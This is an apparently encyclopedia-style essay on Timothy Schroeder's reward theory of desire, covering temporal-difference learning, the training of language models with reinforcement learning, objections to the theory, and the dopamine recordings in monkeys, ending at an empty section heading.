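# The reward theory of desire and reinforcement learning in machines

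## Desire and reinforcement learning: the background

The reward theory of desire is a view in the philosophy of mind about what it is to want something. Timothy Schroeder proposed it in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) and later developed it with Nomy Arpaly. It holds, roughly, that a creature desires a thing when its representations of that thing drive what psychologists call reward-based learning, in which good outcomes strengthen the behaviour that led to them and bad outcomes weaken it. Schroeder argued for the theory from evidence about the brain, but computer scientists also build machines that learn from reward, using methods known as reinforcement learning. Programs that play the board game Go better than any human learned partly in this way, and so did the leading chatbots. If Schroeder is right, some of these machines may want things in the same sense as people do.

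### What desires do, and four theories of what they are

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the example of Nora, who wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, and if she cannot do so at once she will feel the urge to. The thought of tea pleases her and the lack of it bothers her. She keeps thinking about tea, and having some seems to her a good idea. Any theory of desire has to account for effects like these. A less obvious effect is learning. If Nora finds the tea behind a particular cupboard door, she will be quicker to open that door the next time she wants some.

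The three faces in Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* are motivation, pleasure and reward. He takes it as uncontroversial that desire has something to do with each of them. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of the book, he mostly uses "reward" as experimental psychologists do, to mean a cause of reinforcement. In this sense, a reward is whatever makes a creature more likely to repeat what it did, whether or not it is pleasant or earned.

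Most theories pick one of the typical effects as the essence of desire and treat the others as its usual accompaniments. Action-based theories are the most widely held. Michael Smith defends a version on which to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. Dennis Stampe objected with the case of a tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double fault. The belief makes him so nervous that he serves that way. He has the disposition, but he does not want to double fault. There are also apparent desires that no action could serve, such as the desire never to have been born.

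Pleasure-based theories hold that to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to be the case and displeasure when it seems not to be. Critics reply that we feel pleasure because a desire seems to be satisfied, and that an effect of desire cannot also be the desire itself.

On good-based theories, to desire something is to believe that it is good. In a variant from Stampe and Graham Oddie, the thing only has to appear good, much as a stranger can look like Mikhail Gorbachev to someone who knows that he is not. Rats are a problem for these theories because they seem to want to get away from cats, but it is doubtful that they represent anything as good.

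On Schroeder's learning-based theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. Schroeder built on the philosopher Fred Dretske, who had argued that desires determine which outcomes drive such learning. Of all the theories of desire, this one has the least initial plausibility, since nobody learns the word "desire" by studying reinforcement. It also implies that a creature that by its nature could neither move nor feel might still desire sunny days, provided that it could represent them and learn in the right way. Many philosophers find this hard to accept. Schroeder and Arpaly answer with an analogy to water, whose essence is H2O even though nobody learns the word "water" by studying molecules. If desire is a natural kind (a grouping that scientists find useful for explanation and prediction), its essence may also be something that ordinary speakers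 would never guess.

T. M. Scanlon instead ties one sort of desire to attention, and holistic theorists count a state as a desire when it has enough of desire's typical effects, without giving any of them special status. The holistic view is a serious rival to the reward theory for machines, because a machine may well show some of these effects and lack the rest.

Two distinctions apply to all of these theories. An intrinsic desire is a desire for something for its own sake, while an instrumental desire is a desire for something as a means to something else, as when Nora wants the kettle to boil only because she wants tea. A standing desire is one that a person has even when it is not active in her mind, and an occurrent desire is one that is active now. Ben may want new skates for months before he gets them, and he still wants them while he is asleep. Philosophers also usually treat the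 object of a desire as a state of affairs, which they write as P. So, strictly, Nora desires that she drink some tea soon.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system learns how to act to maximize a numerical signal called reward. It isn't told which actions are correct, so it has to discover by trial which ones lead to reward, and the reward may come long after the action that produced it. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's standard textbook, recall noticing in 1979 how little attention researchers had given to the idea of "a learning system that wants something". They meant a system that adapts its behaviour to maximize a special signal from its environment. They used the phrase informally and offered no theory of wanting, but Schroeder's theory raises the possibility that it was accurate.

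*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Nathan Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that should keep a room at 70°F. The *state* is the room's current temperature. The *action* is to turn the heater on or off. The *reward* is 1 whenever the temperature is within two degrees of the target, and 0 otherwise. The *policy* is the part of the learner that turns states into actions. At first the policy is more or less random, and the room swings between hot and cold. Over many rounds of trial and error, the policy changes until it turns the heater on when the room is cold and off when it is warm. How fast the room warms is part of the environment, which the learner can influence but not set.

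The reward also comes from outside. In machine learning, the designers usually write a rule that assigns it, the reward function, to convey what they want the machine to achieve. Animals have no such designer. When an animal eats an apple, it gets a taste, and something in its brain has to turn the taste into a reward. Julia Haas's *Reinforcement learning*, a guide for philosophers of mind, leaves open how brains do this.

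Reward differs from value, which is the total reward a learner can expect from a state onward, given its policy. In Haas's example, drinking coffee may be rewarding in itself, while grinding the beans almost certainly is not. Grinding the beans still has a high value because it is a necessary step toward the coffee. This distinction clearly resembles the one between intrinsic and instrumental desire, and philosophers disagree about whether a theory of desire should refer to reward alone or to value as well. Learners often keep their estimates of value in a separate component, which engineers call a *value function* or *critic*. These estimates allow a machine to act sensibly when there is no immediate reward, which is nearly all of the time in most tasks.

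### The temporal-difference error

The difficulty with value is that it concerns the future. A learner could wait until everything has played out and then correct its estimates, but there is a quicker way. Haas borrows a forecasting example from Sutton. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%. On Tuesday she puts it at 60%. She need not wait for Saturday to see that Monday's figure was probably too high, and she can lower it at once. Temporal-difference learning applies the same trick to reward, and corrects each prediction by the prediction that follows it. The size of the correction depends on an error, written δ:

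δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the learner has just left, s′ is the state it has reached, r is the reward that came with the step, and V is the learner's current estimate of value. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. The first two terms are the reward the learner received plus the discounted value it now expects, and the last term is the value it expected before. If the sum exceeds the old expectation, δ is positive and things are going better than predicted.

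The neuroscientists Nathaniel Daw and Philippe Tobler (2014), in *Value Learning through Reinforcement*, explain the formula with American football. Most plays score no points, so r is 0. But a good play can bring the ball unexpectedly close to the end zone, and the error is then the improvement in the team's prospects. The error can also be negative. When a waiter clears away a glass with a few sips left in it, the drinker loses nothing she already had, but her error is negative and equal in size to the value of those sips.

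The learner then moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new information:

V(s) ← V(s) + αδ

The learning rate α, also between 0 and 1, sets how far.

A small numerical example shows how δ behaves. An animal or a program waits until a light comes on at an unpredictable moment, and shortly afterwards it gets juice worth 1. α is 0.5, γ is 1, and every estimate starts at 0. The value of waiting stays at about 0 because the light could come at any time and most moments of waiting lead only to more waiting. The value after the juice is also 0 because the trial is over.

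On the first trial, the light does not yet predict anything, so δ is 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 when it comes on. The juice is completely unexpected and gives an error of 1 + 0 − 0 = 1. Half of that error is added to the value of the light, which becomes 0.5. On the second trial, the light produces a positive error of 0 + 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. The juice is now half expected, so its error is 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. The third trial follows the same pattern, and on the fourth the juice does not come.

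| Trial | Value of the light beforehand | Error at the light | Error when juice is due | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no juice) | 0.875 | 0.875 | −0.875 | 0.4375 |

With enough rewarded trials, the error at the juice would shrink to 0 and the error at the light would rise to 1. On every rewarded trial the two errors add up to 1, the value of the juice. Learning moves the error signal to the earliest event that predicts the juice, without enlarging it. If a bell always came shortly before the light, the error would in time move to the bell. On the fourth trial the errors add up to 0 because the learner got no juice. The missing juice also has a lasting effect, as it halves the value of the light.

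It is hard to equate desire with the prediction error δ, because juice that a learner fully expects produces no error when it arrives, yet an animal that gets its juice on schedule presumably still wants it. The firing of dopamine neurons in monkeys follows much the same pattern as δ, which is why a theory built on the brain's reward system is relevant to machines.

The same error can also train the policy. In an actor–critic system, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates values and computes δ. A positive δ makes the actor's latest choice more likely in future, and a negative δ makes it less likely. The actor has no direct access to the reward, and the critic has no direct access to the actions. Not every reinforcement learner is divided this way, but in those that are, it is an open question which part would have the desires.

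### How developers make a language model

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are first trained without reinforcement learning. In this stage, called pretraining, developers train a large neural network to predict the next piece of text in an enormous quantity of writing, most of it from the web. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gives the example of the base (pretrained only) version of Meta's Llama 3.1. When he prompted it with "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush, then went off topic, mentioning the governor of Florida, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar.

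In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model is still trained to predict text, but the text now consists of questions or instructions with good answers. About 10,000 examples were enough for OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for later systems. Given a question about the capital of France, a base model may go on to list similar questions about Germany and Italy, whereas a fine-tuned model replies that the capital is Paris.

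Developers introduce reward during feedback training. In the classic method, people compare pairs of answers, and developers use the comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The language model then answers many prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the model's behaviour from changing too much. In newer methods, an automatic check often does the scoring, for example by testing whether the answer to a mathematics problem is right.

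In the terms used for the thermostat, the prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the language model is the policy, but the match is loose. In the standard set-up, the model gets a single reward for a whole answer, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next, so there is no equivalent of the delay between the light and the juice. The policy is also far from random when reinforcement learning starts, because most of what a language model can do comes from pretraining, which involves no reward in the usual sense. Lambert reports that for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model known for its heavy use of reinforcement learning, this stage took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. Reinforcement learning's share of processor time has since grown across the industry.

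Some models get little or no reward directly. Developers can skip the reward model and train a language model on stored pairs of better and worse answers, so that nothing computes a reward during training. In several 2026 recipes, developers train specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning and then train one final model to take on their skills. Lambert counts nine such specialists for Kimi K3 and more than ten for DeepSeek V4. Some of the behaviour of the model that the public uses may therefore come from rewards that other networks received.

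On a pleasure-based theory of desire, whether such a machine has desires depends on whether it feels anything. On an action-based theory, it depends on whether the machine has beliefs that guide its actions. On Schroeder's theory, the machine needs representations and learning of the right sort, connected in the right way, but it doesn't need to feel or move. Reinforcement learners seem to have at least the learning, so if desire is what drives learning of this kind, they may have desires.

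## Schroeder's theory that desire is what drives reward-based learning

Schroeder developed his theory from a narrower claim by Fred Dretske, who supervised his doctoral dissertation. In 1988 Dretske argued that desires determine which outcomes drive reward-based learning. If a thirsty rat gets water for pressing a lever, it will press the lever more often afterwards. Water reinforces the behaviour much less in a rat that has just drunk its fill, so thirst makes the water a reward. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dretske did not develop this claim into a complete theory of desire, and Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *The Nature of Desire*, count him among the philosophers for whom desire is essentially a motivational state. Schroeder held instead that this role in learning is what makes a state a desire, and that motivation is a common effect of desire, though a creature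 could in principle have desires without it.

### The definitions

In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder defines desire in terms of reward. An event is a reward for an organism if the organism's representations of it tend to contribute to a learning signal, as computational theories of reinforcement learning use the term. When representations of P do this, the organism *constitutes P as a reward*. To have an intrinsic desire that P is to use one's capacity to represent P, in perception or thought, to constitute P as a reward.

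"Constitute" is a technical word here. Nora constitutes tea as a reward if her representations of tea are connected to the signal in the right way. She doesn't have to judge that tea is a reward or decide to treat it as one.

In Schroeder's theory, any perceptual or cognitive state can serve as a representation if it is about something and can send output to the reward system. He does not commit to one account of how such states come to be about things. The learning signal is an event that changes the connections between units (neurons, in animals) in a way that can be described mathematically. A positive signal strengthens the dispositions that contributed to the outcome. These can be dispositions to perceive or think as well as to act.

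The words "tend to contribute" matter because juice that a learner fully expects produces no error when it arrives, even though the learner's representation of the juice still contributes to the error calculation. The juice adds 1 and the expectation subtracts 1, so without the juice the error would have been −1. The learner therefore still constitutes juice as a reward, and on Schroeder's theory it still wants juice.

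Schroeder similarly holds that to be averse to P is to constitute P as a punishment, which means that representations of P tend to contribute to a signal whose effect on learning is opposite to that of the reward signal. He distinguishes an aversion to P from a desire for not-P. Suppose Ana wants tomorrow to be dry and Ravi is averse to rain. If it stays dry, Ana is glad and Ravi is relieved. If it rains, Ana is disappointed, while Ravi feels something closer to anxiety. Schroeder traces the difference to separate brain systems for reward and punishment. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, describes the two systems as running in parallel but, like most writers on the theory, concentrates on reward.

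The definition covers only intrinsic desires. Suppose a father wants his daughter to do well in life, for its own sake, and so wants her to be good at her job. Being good at her job is one way of doing well in life, not a means to it in the way that a boiling kettle is a means to Nora's tea. Schroeder and Arpaly call the father's desire about her job a *realizer desire*: a desire for something because it would be an instance of what one wants for its own sake. They regard instrumental and realizer desires as mere manifestations of intrinsic desires combined with beliefs. If the father came to believe that the job was ruining his daughter's life, he would stop wanting her to excel at it, but his intrinsic desire would not change.

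This way of sorting desires has at least one odd result. In *Three Faces of Desire*, Schroeder counts only stable states as intrinsic desires. The desire for food comes and goes with appetite, so he classifies it as instrumental. On this view, what a hungry person wants for its own sake is for her blood sugar and other bodily levels to stay near their set points. The hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, monitors these levels without her awareness. Leonard Katz, who reviewed the book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thought it a stretch to say this of a hungry child reaching for a roll. The same presumably applies to Nora's desire for tea. The objection is a good one, but it applies to the requirement of stability and not to the definition of desire. While the child is hungry, representations of the taste of bread tend to produce a learning signal, so a defender could say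 that the child wants the taste for its own sake during that time.

### Why a desire is an organization and not an episode

Arpaly and Schroeder, in *In Praise of Desire* (2014), illustrate the theory with Juan, a beginner dancing with a more experienced partner. Juan sees his partner approach and takes a matching step backward. His partner smiles, and the dance continues smoothly. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal that makes him more likely to step back at the same moment next time, then the smile was a reward for him in the technical sense, and in some sense he desired it. Pober suggests that this is a realizer desire. The smile signifies something like his partner's approval, which Juan wants for its own sake.

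For Schroeder, to have a standing desire is to be organized so that if a representation of the desired thing occurs, it will contribute to a learning signal. Juan's standing desire for approval can't be the signal itself, because the signal is a burst of brain activity that lasts only a moment. Juan wanted approval before he took the step, and he will still want it that night when he is asleep. A burst of activity might still be a good account of an occurrent desire.

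Pober compares this to a light bulb with a switch, whose parts are connected in a certain way whether or not anyone touches the switch. He adds that the organization is not itself a disposition, although it may be the basis of one, as a sugar crystal's structure is the basis of its tendency to dissolve.

A desire can therefore exist without ever producing a signal. A woman may want her lost brother to be alive and never hear any news of him. Her brain is ready to respond to such news, and on Schroeder's theory that readiness is enough for her to have the desire.

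### The natural-kind argument

The main argument for the theory doesn't depend on what people have in mind when they talk about desire. It treats desire as a natural kind, and it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Desire is whatever causes the familiar effects of desire, such as trying to get a thing, being pleased by it and paying attention to it.
2. In humans and many other animals, a single system, the reward system, is the common cause of these effects.
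3. What the reward system does, in essence, is produce a learning signal.
4. So desires are states of the reward system, namely those that connect representations of things to the learning signal.

Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made this style of argument famous in the 1970s. People picked out gold by its colour and other obvious properties, but its essence is its atomic structure, because that structure explains those properties. Tan's *Can machines have desires?* applies the same reasoning to reward. Rewards strengthen behaviour and cause pleasure, and in Tan's view the learning signal is essential to reward because it most deeply explains both.

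On this approach, we identify desire by its familiar effects, but it may turn out that desire can exist without them. Arpaly and Schroeder accept this. Pober prefers to define a mental state as the typical cause of its effects. He treats the choice as irrelevant to his own dispute with them, but it matters a great deal for creatures unlike us. On the first view, a thing could have desires even if nothing like it ever acted or felt anything, whereas on Pober's, a state that doesn't typically cause the familiar effects is not a desire, whatever it contributes to learning.

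The method can also show that a word covers more than one kind of thing. The philosopher Paul Griffiths applied it to emotion in 1997 and concluded that the word covers at least two kinds, because anger and other basic emotions depend on very different brain mechanisms from the "higher" ones. The usual comparison is jade, a name that turned out to cover two different minerals. The argument fails if desire is like jade, with different systems behind its different effects.

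Schroeder also argues from common sense. To reward someone, you give her something she wants, and a present she doesn't want is no reward, so it seems natural that being rewarded and getting what one desires are the same thing. Katz objects that this confuses two senses of "reward". An everyday reward is something a person has earned or consciously worked for, which the technical sense does not require. A theory of reinforcement can tell us the nature of rewards in the technical sense, but common sense links desire to rewards in the everyday sense. Katz is right that the inference needs a single meaning throughout. The natural-kind argument does not rely on the everyday sense, so it can stand without the argument from common sense.

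### Is the reward system the common cause?

The core of the reward system is two groups of midbrain cells, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra pars compacta. They release dopamine into much of the brain, including the regions that produce voluntary movement and the perigenual anterior cingulate cortex, where Schroeder locates pleasure. The connections between the movement and pleasure regions are much more modest, as one would expect if movement and pleasure had a common cause and neither was the main cause of the other.

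Severe Parkinson's disease kills the dopamine cells that contribute to movement and can leave patients completely paralysed. Tan notes that these patients don't recover voluntary movement by drawing on their beliefs about what it would be best to do. In his review of *In Praise of Desire* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Richard Holton mentions rats engineered to have no functioning dopamine system, which starve unless someone feeds them artificially or stimulates them with caffeine.

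Holton doubts that such cases show that all desires are located in the dopamine system. They suggest only that a desire has to go through that system to produce action. Some desires may be states of the reward system, while others may come from judgements about what would be best. Holton takes this possibility seriously because of self-control, which most researchers attribute to the prefrontal cortex. If all intrinsic desires are of the same type and in the same place, it is puzzling that some can influence self-control and others cannot.

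Holton anticipates that Arpaly and Schroeder could answer that nobody exercises self-control without wanting to. He replies that people may need self-control because they no longer want to behave well when the time comes to act.

Addiction poses a related problem for Schroeder's theory. Addictive drugs stimulate the dopamine signal artificially, so the desire for them can keep growing far out of proportion to any satisfaction. The theory seems to imply that an addict wants the drug far more than she wants to do the right thing. Yet most people judge a parent who leaves small children in a freezing car to take cocaine a little less harshly than one who does it to watch a football match. Arpaly and Schroeder respond that the addict's desire is weaker than her behaviour suggests, because much of that behaviour comes from habit and inflated expectations of reward. Holton objects that people can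 often stop a tic once they notice it, but noticing an addiction does not in itself weaken it. He also thinks that a craving is simply what a very strong desire is like when unsatisfied.

This exposes a gap in the argument, though it doesn't refute the theory. The evidence from Parkinson's disease and the engineered rats concerns a step that desires need in order to cause action, whereas the premise covers everything we call desire. Lauria and Deonna call the idea that the reward system is the key to understanding desire a dogma, and they invite philosophers to scrutinize it.

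Katz also doubts the link with pleasure. He considers Schroeder's account of how dopamine affects learning and the choice of actions well supported, at least as a first approximation, but finds the evidence for a single pleasure center much weaker. The brain-imaging studies that Schroeder cites point to different parts of the cingulate cortex. In a later study, patients with damage there had unstable and sometimes stronger emotions, where Schroeder's account would lead us to expect a lack of feeling. Katz also suggests that pleasure and action may depend on signals looping back and forth between brain regions. The reward system would then be one part of a circuit, and harder to single out as the cause of everything else.

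### Learning or pleasure

Even if one system does cause the familiar effects, its activity can be described in more than one way. Carolyn Morillo used the same method as Schroeder and looked at the same part of the brain, but in 1990 she reached a different conclusion. She argued that the reward system's release of dopamine is itself an episode of pleasure. Because these episodes, together with beliefs, cause action, she identified desires with them. On her reading the third premise is false, because the reward system produces pleasure.

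Two facts support Morillo's view that pleasure is the reward system's release of dopamine. The system's activity coincides with pleasure, and drugs or electrodes that stimulate it cause pleasure. But both would also be true if the reward system were one normal cause of pleasure, as Schroeder believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence that favours his view. Some drugs cause pleasure without acting through the reward system, and rats that have lost their reward systems can still enjoy tastes. If pleasure can occur without the dopamine release, the two cannot be identical. Morillo could say that the release is only one of several things that realize pleasure, but she would then need a new reason to think that it is pleasure and not just a cause of it.

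There is also evidence of reward without pleasure. Tan describes a 1991 study in which hospitalized heroin addicts could earn an injection by pressing a lever 3,000 times within 45 minutes. They did it for as little as 3.75 milligrams of morphine, a dose that subjects in a separate study rated worthless, but not for salt water. In another experiment, electrical stimulation of the hypothalamus made rats eat, but they did not lick their paws or make the other movements that normally indicate a rat likes its food.

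Tan considers such findings conclusive, which is too strong. Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, argues that pleasure can be unconscious, and gives as an example the signals that the gut sends to parts of the brain below the cortex in response to sugar and fat. If he is right, the addicts may have had pleasure that they could not report. Unconscious pleasure would also undermine one of Schroeder's arguments, that reward can't be pleasure because pleasure is always conscious and reinforcement often is not.

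Morillo's claim that desires are episodes is also hard to reconcile with Juan's desire for approval, which lasts through the night. Katz points out that the better pleasure theorists, such as Moritz Schlick, explain action by the pleasure a person takes now in the thought of something to come. This accounts for wanting a thing before getting it, but only while thinking about it. To explain Juan's desire while he sleeps, a pleasure theorist would have to appeal to a disposition to feel such pleasure, and so give up the claim that desires are episodes.

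Schroeder also needs to defend his claim that the reward system is essentially a learning system. By Katz's account, dopamine helps to select what an animal does at the moment and also forms habits over a longer period, and only the second effect is learning. So when a desire moves someone to act, the cause may be the immediate effect of the dopamine rather than anything she has learned from it, and it isn't obvious why the essence of the system should be learning rather than choosing actions. Schroeder's best reply is that the firing of dopamine cells follows the prediction error, which is the information a system needs to improve itself. Choosing an action does not by itself require a comparison with an earlier prediction, so the pattern counts in favour of learning.

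### Radioman

In a 1993 example from Warren Quinn, Radioman turns on any radio he comes across. He gets no pleasure from doing this, sees no reason for it, and doesn't want to hear music or news. He is only disposed to turn radios on. A simple action-based theory implies that he wants the radios on, which seems wrong.

On the reward theory, he need not want it. If the sight of a working radio plays no part in producing learning signals, his behaviour is like a stutter, which a person may be disposed to produce without wanting to. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, similarly distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, or being disposed to try to get it, from being genuinely attracted to it.

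Pober raises a harder version in a note. Suppose Radioman's reward system does produce the right kind of signal when he turns on a radio, and nothing else about him changes. He still feels no pleasure and can give no reason for doing it, but the reward theory implies that he now has a desire.

How strange this is depends on what the signal does. If it is a real learning signal, he will learn over time which rooms have radios and how to get into them, and he may start to notice radios sooner than other things. Quinn's Radioman only responds to radios he happens to come across, but the modified one will come to seek them out, which looks much more like wanting, even in a man who feels nothing. If the signal never changes anything in him, and could not, it probably isn't a learning signal, in which case the theory doesn't imply that he has a desire. The case remains a difficulty for the theory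 only if one thinks that a man can learn to seek out radios without feeling attracted to them or wanting anything.

### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are imaginary creatures that cannot move but have rich emotional lives centered on the weather. They feel hope and delight on some days and despair on others. They seem to want sunshine, although they can do nothing to bring it about. Strawson used them to defend a pleasure-based theory, on which the capacity to feel is enough for having desires.

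Tan uses the Watchers to argue that a thing can be a reward without strengthening any behaviour. The argument is weaker than it looks, because Tan infers that sunshine is a reward for the Watchers from their delight in it, but then denies that pleasure is essential to reward. On Tan's own view, the Watchers are rewarded only if they have a learning signal, and the story doesn't mention one.

A Watcher could have such a signal, which might, for example, make it quicker to notice a break in the clouds or more inclined to think about the next clear morning. In that case, the reward theory and Strawson agree that it wants sunshine. They disagree about a Watcher that always delights in the sun but never learns from it. On the reward theory, this Watcher has no desires, and many people will find that harder to accept than anything the theory implies about Radioman.

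Schroeder can deny that the creature is possible. He holds that pleasure represents an increase in how far one's desires are satisfied. A creature with no desires would have no satisfaction to represent, so it's hard to see how its states could be pleasure. This reply depends on his theory of pleasure, which Katz finds little reason to accept. Among other things, the theory does not explain the pleasure of a treat that one fully expected, or of being in a relaxed mood.

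### The charge that nobody learns the concept this way

Schroeder and Arpaly answer this charge with an analogy to water, which shows that an unfamiliar theory can be true but gives no reason to believe any particular theory. Chemists and ordinary speakers agreed about nearly all samples of water before anyone knew its composition. Philosophers, however, have less to check a theory of desire against, because they disagree about whether many cases are desires, including the Weather Watchers and the wish never to have been born.

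A theory of desire has to get the clear cases right, just as a chemist would be mistaken to claim that rivers contain no water. The hungry child therefore matters more than Radioman, because everyone agrees that a hungry child wants to eat, and most would say that it wants this for its own sake. A reward theorist is better off giving up the requirement of stability than denying that the child has this desire.

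### A brain mechanism or a function

Whether the theory applies to machines depends on what the natural kind is. Arpaly and Schroeder call intrinsic desires "states of the brain", and the evidence for the theory comes from animals. If the kind is a particular mechanism made of neurons and dopamine, no computer program has desires, however well it learns.

The analogy with water helps defend the theory despite its unfamiliarity, but it could also prevent the theory from applying to machines. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the liquid that fills the lakes looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, XYZ. He concluded that it is not water. By the same reasoning, a program that learns from reward without a brain might have a state that resembles desire but is something else.

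Not every useful kind is defined by what its members are made of, however. Biologists learn a lot by classing spiders and lions together as predators, despite their very different bodies. Schroeder treats learning similarly. In *Three Faces of Desire* he writes that nothing in learning theory forbids "very different, even inorganic, units" from playing the roles that neurons play in us. He holds that reward-based learning occurs in any system that mathematics can correctly describe as learning in this way. Tan also holds that creatures with quite different machinery could constitute things as rewards. Pober treats the reward system as a functional kind, defined by its inputs, its outputs and the computation between them. He adds that the dopamine circuit that carries out this function in mammals is a neural kind in its own right. The question is then whether desire belongs to the functional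 kind or the neural one.

Arpaly and Schroeder count something as a natural kind if it is useful to scientists at whatever level of investigation is relevant to psychological phenomena. Reward-based learning does well on this test, since the same equations are useful to people who study monkeys and people who build programs. But someone who doubts that programs have minds will doubt that their behaviour is a psychological phenomenon.

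Most philosophers who use this method prefer another view of natural kinds, which is less favourable to machines. On this view, a kind is a cluster of properties that some mechanism keeps together. In mammals, learning from reward comes with action, feeling and attention. A program that only learned from reward would have just one of these properties, so it might fall outside the kind. Arpaly and Schroeder do not commit to any theory of natural kinds, so they have neither accepted this result nor ruled it out.

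The functional reading fits Schroeder's argument better. He chose learning over pleasure because of the signal's form and the information it carries, not because of dopamine's chemistry. If biologists found an animal that acted and learned as we do but used a different chemical to carry the same signal, the view that dopamine is the essence of desire would imply that the animal wanted nothing, which is hard to believe.

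Schroeder's definitions need one adjustment to fit the functional reading. In *Three Faces of Desire*, he describes a representation as something located in a perceptual or cognitive centre *of the brain*. If learning can take place in other materials, representation must be able to as well, and a machine would then need something that functions as such a centre and feeds the learning signal. Because very simple devices can compute a prediction error, whether a machine has desires must depend mostly on whether it meets the representation requirement.

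## The dopamine evidence, and whether desire lies in reward received or expected

Schroeder's argument depends on the claim that the essential function of the brain's reward system is to produce a learning signal. Most of the evidence for this comes from recordings that the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and his collaborators made from single dopamine neurons in monkeys. Even if the claim is true, it leaves open whether desire lies in the reward an animal receives or the reward it expects. Schroeder and Arpaly think it lies in received reward, while Pober, who accepts most of their theory, thinks it lies in expected reward.

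### The monkey recordings

Schultz, Apicella and Ljungberg (1993), in *Responses of Monkey Dopamine Neurons to Reward and Conditioned Stimuli*, recorded from two macaques that were learning to work for apple juice. The monkey rested its hand on a key in front of two levers. A light above one lever showed which was correct on that trial, and another light signalled the monkey to reach. Half a second after the monkey touched the correct lever, it got a drop of juice. The task had three versions, each harder than the last. In the first, both lights came on together. In the second, the lever light came on a second before the signal to reach. In the third, the lever light went off after a second, and the monkey had to remember the correct lever until the signal, which came 2.5 to 3.5 seconds after the lever light came on.

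While the monkeys were learning, 19 of 76 dopamine neurons fired a burst when the juice arrived. Once the monkeys had mastered a task, only 14 of 163 did. The lights produced bursts both during and after learning: 44 of the 76 neurons responded to the lever light during learning, and 71 of the 163 did afterwards. The lights probably produced bursts from the start because the monkeys had already learned a simpler task with a light and a lever.

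Sometimes a monkey touched the wrong lever and got no juice. The researchers had enough of these trials to study nine of the neurons that responded to juice. Firing fell in all nine when the juice would have come, by 59% on average. The monkey could not see or hear anything happen at that moment, so the drop must have depended on what it expected.

The shift from juice to light is clearer in the simpler task that Schultz, Dayan and Montague describe in their review *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (1997). A monkey has to touch a lever when a small light comes on. Before training, most dopamine neurons fire just after the juice. After several days of training, they fire when the light comes on and no longer respond to the juice. The paper presents a computer model that learns by temporal-difference errors, and the model's error signal moves from the reward to the earliest cue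 in the same way. The model and the neurons also agree on timing. When juice came half a second earlier or later than usual, the neurons fired for it again, but their firing dipped at the usual time only if the juice was late.

*Dopamine neurons report an error in the temporal prediction of reward* (1998) found that the neurons' responses tracked changes in what monkeys could predict during individual learning episodes. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* reports that the dopamine burst at a cue also grows with the probability and amount of the reward the cue predicts. The burst doesn't distinguish a likely small reward from an unlikely large one if the two are worth the same on average.

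Surprise also affects what animals learn. If a rat has learned that a light means food, and experimenters then add a sound to the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound. Psychologists call this blocking. The usual explanation is that the food is no longer surprising, so there is no error to learn from.

This is good evidence that the brain computes something like a prediction error, but the recordings also show that the signal carries little information. Apple and juice produced similar bursts. Schultz and colleagues point out that an animal guided only by this signal might learn to approach food when it is thirsty. The signal therefore can't determine what an animal desires. This is no difficulty for Schroeder's theory, on which the object of a desire comes from the representation that feeds the signal. The signal may also be richer than the early recordings suggested. *Model-based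 predictions for dopamine* (Langdon, Sharpe and colleagues, 2017) reviews findings that dopamine errors reflect other features of an expected outcome as well as its value.

Dopamine neurons also do not seem to hold the expectation itself. In the 1993 experiment, none of them stayed active while the monkey waited for the signal telling it to reach. Neurons in the striatum and the frontal cortex, which receive dopamine, do show this kind of sustained activity. A burst marks a change in what the animal expects, and the expectation is presumably stored elsewhere.

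### What Parkinson's disease adds

Recordings show when dopamine neurons fire but not what would happen without them. Parkinson's disease gives some indication of that. Schultz (1986), in *Responses of Midbrain Dopamine Neurons to Behavioral Trigger Stimuli in the Monkey*, notes that patients and experimental animals whose midbrain dopamine system has been destroyed are less able to start an action, move or think. Schroeder relies on the paralysis of patients with severe Parkinson's as evidence that the reward system causes action.

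It is less clear that these patients cannot move because they lack the learning signal. The bursts in the monkeys lasted about a tenth of a second, and Schultz and colleagues concluded that dopamine neurons do not encode the preparation of movement. But dopamine neurons also fire slowly between bursts, which maintains a steady background level of dopamine in the brain. Patients lose this too, and that loss may be why they cannot move. If so, the cells that produce the learning signal also make movement possible, but by a separate process. Schroeder could still say that a single system does both, but he could not use the patients' paralysis as evidence that the learning signal moves people to act.

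### Berridge and Robinson: wanting without learning

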